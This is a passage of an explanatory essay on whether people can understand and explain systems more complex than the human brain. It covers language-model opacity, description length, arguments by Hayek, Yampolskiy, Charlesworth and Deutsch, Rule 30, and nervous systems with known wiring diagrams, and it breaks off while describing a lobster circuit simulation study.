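# Whether people can understand a system more complex than the human brain, and communicate with it

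## What it means to understand a system, and when one is more complex than a brain

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products built on them. Each model has at its core an artificial neural network, which is made of a very large number of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, set how strongly one unit affects another. A unit's activation is the number it takes while the network processes a particular input.

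Anyone who has a language model's weights can read all of them and record every activation while the model answers a question. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode for each neuron. Neuroscientists have nothing close to this. Researchers can trace some individual steps in a model's computation, but nobody can tell from the weights and activations why a model generally prefers one answer to another, or what it will do with a new prompt.

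A system's structure is its parts and how they connect, as recorded in a wiring diagram or a list of weights. Its dynamics are how its state changes as it runs, and why it ends in one behaviour and not another. A system is opaque when people can inspect its structure but nobody can explain its behaviour from that structure.

Large language models are opaque in this sense. The human brain is not yet, because nobody has its full structure to inspect. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to show single connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Recordings of single cells in living people cover hundreds of neurons at most. Missing data could therefore account for a neuroscientist's failure to explain a brain, but not for a failure to explain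 a language model.

In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), the amateur researcher James Henry objects that the popular phrase "black box" merges the claim that nobody can look inside a system with the claim that nobody has finished understanding what they see there. Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside it, but nobody fully understands what they see, and Henry points out that nobody fully understands brains either.

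### Four things people call understanding

People say they understand a system when they can predict its behaviour, change it on purpose, briefly explain how it works, or build a working copy. These abilities often go together, so it is easy to take one as proof of the rest.

People can predict, control and copy a system without being able to explain it, as they do when they grow tomatoes. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, used the plant as a comparison when talking to Quanta Magazine, saying that people water it and weed around it without knowing how it works. A gardener can predict what a tomato seed will become and roughly when the fruit will ripen, and can change how the plant grows by pinching out its side shoots. The gardener can also push one of those shoots into wet soil, where it will root and become a second plant with the same genes. The gardener can do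 all this without knowing how a leaf turns light into sugar, while a plant physiologist may be able to explain that process and still fail to keep a tomato plant alive.

The same gaps cause problems in science. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might predict the relief quite well from the headaches, but the headaches don't cause it, since a painkiller that stops them doesn't change the relief. Control can mislead too. Researchers usually conclude that a group of neurons is responsible for a behaviour if silencing those neurons changes it, but according to the essay, people have changed a behaviour in artificial networks by editing weights outside the part that such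 a test had identified.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain a simulation if its outputs match the original's, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. Only an emulation is a full working copy, and emulating a human brain is a distant goal. Language models are much easier to copy because some developers publish their weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download these weights and run an exact duplicate without learning any more about how the model works.

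So for language models the copying is trivial, and control and prediction are at least partly available. The short explanation is the hard part.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models share a design called the transformer. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a technical paper on running the model.

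The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A.X K2, a Korean model that the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, has 61. Each layer does two things. Its attention step brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. Its feed-forward step works on each vector separately: every unit, or neuron, multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes a correction, which the program adds to what is already there. If h is the vector for one token, a layer in simplified form does this:

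h ← h + attention(h, vectors of earlier tokens)

h ← h + feedforward(h)

Each token has a running vector that every layer reads and updates, so later layers can use what earlier ones have added. In the text "The capital of France is", the running vector at "is" starts with little more than the identity of that word. Attention steps can bring in information from "capital" and "France", and by the last layer the vector has to contain the information that ranks "Paris" above the other candidates. A final step turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

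The weights stay fixed as the model processes text, while the activations, including the running vector, are new for each text. The weights and their layout are the model's structure, and the sequence of activations is its dynamics. Many recent models also divide the feed-forward step into blocks called experts and use only a few at a time. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in such a layer and selects 16 for each token, in addition to two that every token uses. A.X K2 has 688 billion weights but uses only 33 billion on any one token.

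Nobody writes the rules that the weights embody. Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token in a snippet of real text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Engineers do write the layout of the network and the training procedure, but those are short. The machine-learning researcher Timothy Lillicrap and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, that network consists of millions of weights, and the two researchers could inspect every one and still not be able to say how the network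 tells a cat from a dog.

### Description length

A multiplication table up to ten times ten lists 100 products, and one up to a thousand times a thousand lists a million. One sentence can replace both tables: to multiply a by b, add up b copies of a. This rule stays the same length however large the table gets, and it also gives products that no table has listed.

Description length is the length of the shortest complete statement of what a system does. A system is compressible if that statement is much shorter than the list of its parts. Real systems seldom follow a rule perfectly, so the measure has to allow for exceptions. Suppose the big table contains three misprints. The shortest description is then the rule plus a note of the three wrong entries. The philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann give the general form in Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*.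 A model M compresses a body of data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is length in bits. L(M) is the cost of writing down the rule, and L(D|M) is the cost of whatever the rule leaves over, here the misprints. In a table of random numbers, the exceptions would take as much space as the table itself, and the rule would save nothing.

Shortening a description doesn't necessarily help people understand what it describes. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Tycho Brahe's records of the planets in shorthand, from which astronomers learn nothing new. Johannes Kepler reduced the same records to three laws, and could then work out where a planet would be on days that Brahe had never recorded. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats generalisation as the thing to explain in a neural network, meaning how the network uses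 regularities in its training data to handle inputs that were not in that data.

Nobody knows whether anything like Kepler's laws exists for a mind or a language model. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules that Lillicrap and Kording give. For Go, nobody has found a compact set of rules that plays well, despite centuries of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a system with human-like abilities is at least as hard to reduce to compact rules as Go, because most of what it contains comes from a messy world. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them, and these facts don't follow from any principle. Researchers have shrunk image-recognition networks to around 100,000 adjustable numbers, but the smaller networks are no easier for a person to understand.

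They propose looking for the short description in the rules of learning and development instead. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, and the brain has 100 trillion or more connections. That is less than one bit for every ten thousand connections, so the genome cannot list them one by one. The rules for growing a brain may therefore be far shorter than any description of the grown brain.

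The argument is a conjecture, and it is weak because the machinery that stores, finds and combines facts about balloons may have a short description even if the facts themselves do not, just as a library's cataloguing system can be summarized briefly even though its holdings cannot. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that somebody may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

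Queloz and Beckmann give a reason not to expect such a description to appear by itself. People need to show others that they are competent and to teach what they know, and both are easier with a few principles that can be explained in conversation. Training a network only to predict accurately doesn't reward it for finding such principles. They expect such training to produce what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow. On this view, networks are hard to understand because of what their training rewarded, and not necessarily because of a limit of the human mind.

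### More complex than the human brain?

The human brain has far more neurons than current models have units. The usual figure is 86 billion neurons, but it is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to the brains of four men, which support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The same method applied to five women's brains gave 61 to 73 billion. In Kimi K3, the 896 experts in one layer have 3,072 units each, or about 2.75 million in total. A hundred such layers would have about one three-hundredth as many units as the brain has neurons. But the number of units is a poor guide to complexity. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, and that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum.

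Connections make a better comparison. Zhang's *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a Moonshot representative likened parameters to the brain's neural connections at K3's launch. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the largest model with downloadable weights, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons act on one another, or roughly 35 to 350 times as many. In April 2026 Elon Musk said that Grok models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The brain would still have at least ten times as many synapses as the larger of these has parameters. Developers of closed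 models often keep their sizes secret, so the largest existing model may be bigger than the published figures. A synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry and timing, while a parameter is a single number, and neuroscientists do not know how much of that extra detail matters.

If complexity is measured in operations per second, whether a system exceeds the brain depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Estimates for the brain run from 10^15 to 10^17, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) says the question has "no canonical answer". A common rule of thumb is two operations per active weight per token. At 100 tokens a second, A.X K2 would then perform about 7 × 10^12 operations a second, at least 150 times fewer than a brain. But a data centre runs many conversations at once, and about 1,500 of them would together reach 10^16, the middle estimate for the brain.

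Description length would be the most relevant measure of complexity, but nobody knows it for either side of the comparison. Parameter counts can be very misleading. A network the size of K3 filled with the output of a random-number generator would have 2.8 trillion weights and produce gibberish, but a few lines would describe it completely by giving the layout, the generator and its starting value. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) develops a theory that measures a network's complexity by how far it can be compressed without losing performance, which is more relevant than its parameter count. No comparable measurement exists for a human brain.

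"More complex than the human brain" is therefore partly a claim about future systems. No current model qualifies by published counts of connections, and nobody can tell whether any qualifies by description length. But even much smaller systems can be hard to understand. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about how it works. So a failure to explain a system does not prove that it is more complex than the brain, or that people can't understand it.

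Two questions remain. Can people understand a system more complex than their own brains, especially in the sense of giving a short explanation of how it works? If they cannot, can they still communicate with it, learning from its answers and judging when to rely on them?

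## Hayek's argument that no mind can explain its equal

Friedrich Hayek argued that people can never fully explain a system at least as complex as their own brains. The argument is in the last chapter of *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on how the nervous system produces sensations. Hayek is best known as an economist, but he first sketched the book's theory as a student in Vienna, when he was unsure whether to become an economist or a psychologist. He developed the sketch into the book some thirty years later.

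### To explain is to classify

According to Hayek, a person who explains something forms a model of it in the brain, and can then say which elements the result depends on and how it would change if one of them were different. The model needs parts whose behaviour the person already knows, and Hayek thinks the brain gets these parts by sorting nerve impulses into classes. Impulses belong to the same class if they have the same effects when they occur with the same other impulses. When a person perceives something as red or loud, the brain has put it in such a class. Building a model means classifying many elements jointly and working out what their combination will produce. On this view, explaining is a kind of classifying, so any limit on what a system can classify also limits what it can explain.

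He then compares the complexity of a sorter with that of the things it sorts. Suppose a machine sorts apples by ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether the apple is ripe and whether it has a bruise. Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the sorter files it, which is ten for each apple. The machine must be able to handle all 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of those properties. With twenty properties, there are more than a million. Hayek measures the machine's complexity by the number of combinations to which it can respond differently, so the machine is always much more complex than the apple.

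Hayek himself gave two examples. A machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond to many lengths, though any one object has only one. A calculator whose display stops at 999,999,999 cannot show the number of different sums it can do, because 500 million pairs of different numbers add up to that top figure alone.

Hayek extends this to models. To predict what a combination of parts will do, a model-builder must also be able to represent how each part would behave in other combinations, so the model-builder has to be more complex than anything it models. He concludes that an explainer can deal only with things less complex than itself, so a human brain cannot fully explain a human brain. A more complex brain might be able to, but it could not fully explain itself. People would be even less able to explain something more complex than a human brain.

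### Explanation of the principle

Hayek thought that people could still know something about minds. He used the term "explanation of the principle" for knowing how a system works in general without being able to predict its particular behaviour. Most people understand clocks in this way. They know how the mechanism turns the hands at a constant speed, but they can't tell from this where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. A physicist may know everything about how waves form on water and still be unable to predict the shape of the next wave at one spot in the ocean.

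Hayek treated the limit on explanation as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out. With a clock, people can usually add detail until the prediction is good enough. The weather has too many variables for anyone to measure and handle, though meteorologists may push that limit back. Hayek thought the limit was absolute only for the mind, and he called the idea of a mind explaining itself "nonsense in the literal meaning of the word".

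Hayek rejects the objection that people could explain the mind one piece at a time. He thinks each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so a full physical account of one would have to include the rest. This is a claim about how minds are organised, not about counting, and it could be false. If the parts of a system interact only weakly, people can study them separately.

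He also concedes that people who know the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what it will do. The builders would know in advance only that the machine's results would agree with the principles they had built into it. Engineers who write a short training procedure and end up with a language model are in much the same position. The concession weakens Hayek's argument, because the explainer could then be a person and a machine together, and he sets no limit on the machine's complexity.

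A more basic problem is that the counting doesn't show that equals cannot classify each other. A kitchen scale that distinguishes thousands of weights can weigh another scale of the same make, because the second scale has only one weight and that is all the cook wants to know. Hayek's conclusion follows only if an explanation of a brain must cover every respect in which one brain could differ from another, so that the explainer needs a separate response for each possible brain. Scientists don't demand this of explanations elsewhere. A cardiologist can explain how hearts pump blood without a separate response for every possible heart.

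### More states than a mind has

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a simpler counting argument in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). He treats every possible design for a mind as a whole number. Each design is finite, but there are infinitely many, so some minds have far more possible states than a human mind. He then applies the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. If a mind has more states than the person studying it, at least two of its states must correspond to the same state of the person, who cannot tell them apart. Yampolskiy concludes that people can never fully understand such minds.

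The problem with this is that a system can have vastly more possible states than the brain and still be easy to understand. The highest estimate in the previous section gave the brain 1,000 trillion synapses. If each stores 100 bits, a generous guess, the synapses have 2^(10^17) possible states. A row of 10^18 lamps, each lit or dark, has 2^(10^18). Suppose that every second, each lamp takes the state its left-hand neighbour had a second earlier. A child can understand this row and even predict it exactly. In a hundred seconds, lamp number 5,000 will be in the state that lamp number 4,900 is in now.

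The pigeonhole principle does apply to the row of lamps, since nobody could have a separate thought for each of its states. But understanding the row doesn't require that, because one sentence can describe all the states. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest description, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity, and for the lamps it is very small. Yampolskiy himself suggests measuring minds this way in *The Universe of Minds*.

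### Accuracy and compression

Yampolskiy's later argument does deal with descriptions. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that some decisions of a very advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that decides on mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts with all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation of only the one or two most important facts would be clear, but he counts it as inaccurate because the others also contributed.

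He then reduces explanation to lossless compression, the kind used to make zip files. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model and keep everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every file. There are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't be given a shorter string of its own. Among long strings of a given length, any method can shorten fewer than one in 500 by ten bits or more.

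The counting argument covers all possible strings, most of which are random noise. Zip programs are still useful because the files people have, such as letters and spreadsheets, are full of regularities. Trained networks are not random strings either, because training fits their weights to regularities in the data. So the argument shows that incompressible decisions can exist, but not how often an AI will make one.

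Yampolskiy anticipates part of this when he says that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then pass up better ones. He assumes, without showing it, that the best decisions are often incompressible. One of his own examples is evidence against this. A chess program that sacrifices its queen can justify the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves.

His standard of accuracy is also too strict. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that her income and debts decided the case, and that no change in the other 98 facts would have reversed the decision. If the bank has checked this, the explanation is short and entirely accurate, even though it is incomplete.

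People who build simulations know this difficulty as Bonini's paradox, after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. A map as large as the country it shows would be perfectly accurate but unusable. Harry Beck's 1931 design for the London Underground map gets the distances wrong, but passengers can see at once where to change trains. If only a complete model counts as an explanation, then Yampolskiy is right that people cannot understand an advanced AI, but by the same standard they don't understand the Underground.

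### What an agent can prove about its equal

Yampolskiy also cites the Comprehensibility Theorem, by Arthur Charlesworth of the University of Richmond. It has a rigorous proof, unlike the counting arguments, but it covers less than its name suggests.

The theorem is about halting problems, which are questions about whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Many famous problems in mathematics can be restated as halting problems. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one. Any programmer can understand such a program completely, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it would never stop.

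Suppose a program S is written to solve halting problems but may often get them wrong. A programmer can use S to build a second program, S′, that runs S on the question of whether S′ itself will stop, and then does the opposite. If S predicts that S′ will stop, S′ runs for ever. If S predicts that S′ will run for ever, S′ stops. If S never produces an answer, S′ waits for ever. S therefore never gives a correct answer about S′. But somebody who knows enough about S can work out which case applies and prove what S′ will do.

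Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the result roughly as follows. If an agent can correctly deduce certain properties of a program S that concern whether S's answers are correct, the agent can also deduce that S lacks the agent's ability to solve halting problems. So no agent can correctly deduce these properties of a program that solves every halting problem the agent can solve. The agent may be a person, a computer or a team of both. Allowing the agent to make mistakes elsewhere is an advantage over older arguments from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which assume that human reasoning never contradicts itself.

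This standard of knowledge is extremely demanding, though, because the agent must be able to prove, for every possible program, whether S answers wrongly about it. People can understand software very well without such knowledge. Someone may know exactly how a chess program chooses its moves and still be unable to prove, for every possible position, whether its move is a mistake.

Charlesworth's theorem is about software. An earlier version contained the word "understand", which he removed in 2014 to make the statement clearer. To extend the theorem to minds, he needs an assumption that he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It holds that fully understanding something in the physical world requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true, and even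 when he assumes it, he draws a conclusion only about agents' knowledge of themselves.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that human thought is not a computation, or it has a "blind spot" in what it can comprehend about itself, or both. He also applies this to any finite group of people, and to the group's understanding of an AI that accurately simulated it. But the limitation is very specific for each person or group. They could still understand a great deal about how they think, and the limitation gives no reason to expect that most of a brain or a language model will stay unexplained.

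### Rule 30

The Fermat program is short and easy to understand, but its behaviour was very hard to foresee. A small change to the rule for the row of lamps can make it behave similarly. Each lamp still copies its left-hand neighbour if the lamp and its right-hand neighbour are both dark. Otherwise it takes the opposite state to its left-hand neighbour. The mathematician and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls this Rule 30 and usually draws it as a row of black and white cells, with each new row below the last.

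With 1 for black and 0 for white, a table can give the whole rule:

| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line is eight bits long, and 00011110 is the number 30 in binary. Anyone can apply the rule with a pencil. Starting from one black cell in an endless white row, the first four steps are:

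| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

At step 2, for example, the middle cell is white because the three cells above it are all black, and the table turns 111 into 0. The first five cells in the middle column are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that this column doesn't settle into a repeating cycle in the first billion steps. Of those billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, about what a fair coin would give.

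The obvious way to find the middle cell at step n is to fill in all the rows before it, which takes a number of cell updates proportional to n². In 2019 nobody knew a real shortcut. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column: whether finding its cell at step n always takes work at least proportional to n, whether the column ever starts to repeat, and whether its proportions of black and white cells are exactly equal in the long run.

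Wolfram calls the lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility. Learning what such a system will do takes as much work as running it. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* describes this as a fundamental limit on what people can predict about many systems in nature. The irreducibility of Rule 30 was still a conjecture when Wolfram announced the prizes.

People can nevertheless prove general facts about Rule 30. Every row from step 2 onwards begins with two black cells and a white one, as anyone can check from the table. Wolfram mentions in *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics* that small disturbances always grow. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both end up repeating. Her proof relies on the rule also working sideways. Anyone who knows two neighbouring columns can calculate the column to their left, then the next one, and so on.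 If both columns repeated from some step onwards, every column further to the left would have to repeat with them. But a column far enough to the left is still white for a whole cycle after that step, so it would have to stay white for ever. It doesn't, because the black edge of the pattern eventually reaches it.

People have a very good explanation of the principle for Rule 30, but they can't predict its later states without working through the earlier ones. This resembles Hayek's distinction, but Hayek thought that prediction fails because a system is too complex for the mind studying it. Rule 30 takes up only eight bits, and even a far larger mind would have to work through the rows if it knew no shortcut. Failure to predict a system in detail is therefore not evidence that the system is more complex than a brain.

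### Concepts a mind cannot form

Even a short description is useless to people who cannot grasp the concepts in it. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey can presumably grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp what an electron is but monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason to think that the series ends with a species that can understand everything.

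His main example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people will never form a concept of that property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and he argues that looking at brain tissue will not show this either. His argument does not depend on size, since the missing theory might be quite short and still be as far beyond people as the theory of relativity is beyond five-year-olds.

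McGinn's claim is harder to refute than Hayek's, partly because it is hard to tell a problem people can't solve from one they haven't solved yet. McGinn himself admits that John Locke now looks mistaken for believing, in the seventeenth century, that the true science of matter was permanently beyond human minds. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry object that McGinn needs people to be unable even to represent the true theory, which their being baffled doesn't show. Physicists cannot picture much of what quantum mechanics describes, but they can write the theory down and use it to build lasers.

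An AI might still rely on alien concepts, which people could not grasp even with effort and a good explanation. McGinn gives a reason to take that possibility seriously, but no evidence that any existing system has such concepts.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people face any such limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything any other mind can. Part of his case is that any general-purpose computer can run any program another can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. An AI might think faster than people and keep more in mind, but Deutsch thinks people can make up that difference with computers of their own. He regards the idea that some things are beyond human explanation as little better than belief in the supernatural.

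People can also understand more by dividing the work. Nobody knows every part of an airliner in detail, but thousands of engineers can design one together, and if it crashes, investigators can often find out why. Hayek's limit would apply to the whole group, including its libraries and computers, which together form a much larger apparatus than any one brain. Even if the group could not fully explain itself, it might be able to explain one brain or one neural network.

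But a person can run a program without understanding it. A.X K2, the Korean language model described earlier, performs about 66 billion operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A person doing one operation every second, day and night, would need about 2,100 years to produce a single token by hand, and still wouldn't know why the model produced that token rather than another. Deutsch doesn't equate explaining with carrying out instructions, so the universality of computers cannot by itself show that people are universal explainers. His argument also requires every system to have an explanation that people can work through in the time they have.

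Yampolskiy grants that people and very advanced machines might be the same kind of computer if time were unlimited, but he points out that time is limited. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion. Paper and computers reduce that disadvantage, but how much it matters depends on the length of the explanation. Seven items at a time is enough for a ten-page explanation, but if an explanation runs to ten billion pages and nobody can shorten it, Deutsch's claim may be true in principle and make no practical difference.

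### What survives of the argument

Hayek's conclusion is right about incompressible systems, because explaining one requires taking in nearly all of it, and a large enough one won't fit into any human mind. The conclusion is also right if understanding a system requires predicting it in full detail, although by that standard, people don't understand Rule 30 either. Neither point rules out a short explanation of how a particular complex system works.

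Whether a brain or a trained network has a short description is an empirical question, and nobody can answer it from the number of parts. To be useful, the description must also save people from running the whole process again. The eight bits of Rule 30 determine every later row, but they don't give anyone a quick way to find out whether a particular cell is black. Similarly, the training program, the data and the random starting weights together determine what a network becomes, but knowing them doesn't explain how it reaches an answer.

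One way to test Hayek's conclusion is to compare explanations of networks of different sizes. If a network with ten times as many weights takes only slightly more pages to explain, greater complexity need not put it beyond human understanding. If the explanation has to grow as fast as the network, people will eventually be unable to follow it, and Hayek's conclusion will hold in practice even though his argument doesn't prove it.

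## Worm, crab and fly: nervous systems with a known wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons, but people have not finished explaining how it works, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published its connectome, a map of all the connections between its neurons, after a decade of work by hand. The map was part of a plan to relate the worm's genes and nervous system to its behaviour. Jain and Lichtman write in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that a grand synthesis of the three has been elusive.

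### What the worm's map leaves out

The connectome did help biologists learn what single neurons do. A worm speeds up when something touches its tail, and biologists found the neurons it needs for this by killing cells with a laser. But the connectome hadn't shown which connections would matter. The touch-sensitive cells in the tail have 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes is essential to the response, and only a few of the synapses are with that class.

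A synapse can excite the next neuron, making it more active, or inhibit it. The map shows where neurons meet and how many synapses they share, but it often doesn't show which effect a synapse has, how strong it is or how fast. The neuron AFD, for instance, excites its neighbour AIY because it releases neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules, even though it also has the machinery to inhibit AIY. Neuropeptides can also drift through the fluid around the cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor, including neurons with no connection to the sender.

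Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured signals between neurons directly. They engineered worms in which light could activate one neuron at a time while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the others. Every 30 seconds they activated a neuron in the head, chosen mostly at random, and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the second neuron responded to activation of the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

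They then built a computer model of the same neurons to predict their responses from the anatomy. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from the genes that the cells express. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly in the real worm, but the overall agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every pair, the model scored below zero. Many pairs with a direct synapse between them passed no detectable signal.

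The model might have failed only because its connections had the wrong strengths and signs. To check this, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. This improved the match, but it was still poor. They also tested 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Predictions from the anatomy matched these worms' signals somewhat better than those of normal worms, which suggests that part of the mismatch comes from signals that travel outside the wiring.

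The neuron RID is the clearest case. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the response shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some in less than a second.

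The experiment had limits. The worms could not move around, and the added genes made the strain much slower than ordinary worms even when free to move. Activating one neuron at a time cannot show what happens when several act together. The anatomical model also depended on assumptions about timing that may be wrong, although the findings about silent synapses and responses to RID don't depend on the model.

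Models of parts of the worm can do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core group of neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement. It compares the simulated effects of stimulating each neuron with the measurements of Randi and colleagues. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which simulates the worm from its wiring, finds groups of cooperating neurons that differ from those in the measured atlas.

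The 1986 map of the worm's nervous system recorded which neurons touch, but left out much of what passes between them. People often cite the worm as proof that a complete map of a nervous system doesn't explain it, but the atlas suggests only that a map of contacts isn't enough.

### One stomach, several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of nerve cells that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, it has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm about every 5 to 15 seconds. The two rhythms move different regions of the stomach to filter and chew food.

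Neuromodulators affect which rhythms the ganglion produces and which neurons take part. These chemicals change how neurons and synapses behave, sometimes for minutes or hours. According to *A small systems approach to motor pattern generation (2002)*, more than 15 of them act on the ganglion. The review *Dopamine* describes how dopamine alone alters the currents through the neurons' membranes, the strength of their synapses and the place on a nerve fibre where impulses start.

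*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a neuron called LPG in the crab *Cancer borealis*. LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, because it has electrical connections to the cells that set that rhythm's pace. When researchers add a particular neuropeptide and silence one other neuron, LPG also joins a second rhythm, alternating short, fast bursts with long, slow ones, although its wiring hasn't changed. Nobody could tell from the wiring diagram alone which rhythm LPG belongs to, because that depends on the chemicals around it.

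### Twenty million model circuits

Biologists can't set every property of a real ganglion, but they can in a simulation. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) reduces the pyloric circuit to a model with three cells and seven inhibitory synapses. In the real rhythm, three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order: PD, then LP, then PY. LP and PY fire when they rebound from inhibition, so the order depends on which of them recovers first.

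The researchers gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overpower the receiving cell. This made 135,000 combinations. They also chose five versions each of the first two cells and six of the third, which made 150 combinations. They simulated every circuit they could build from these:

135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000

About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order with the right gaps. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range.

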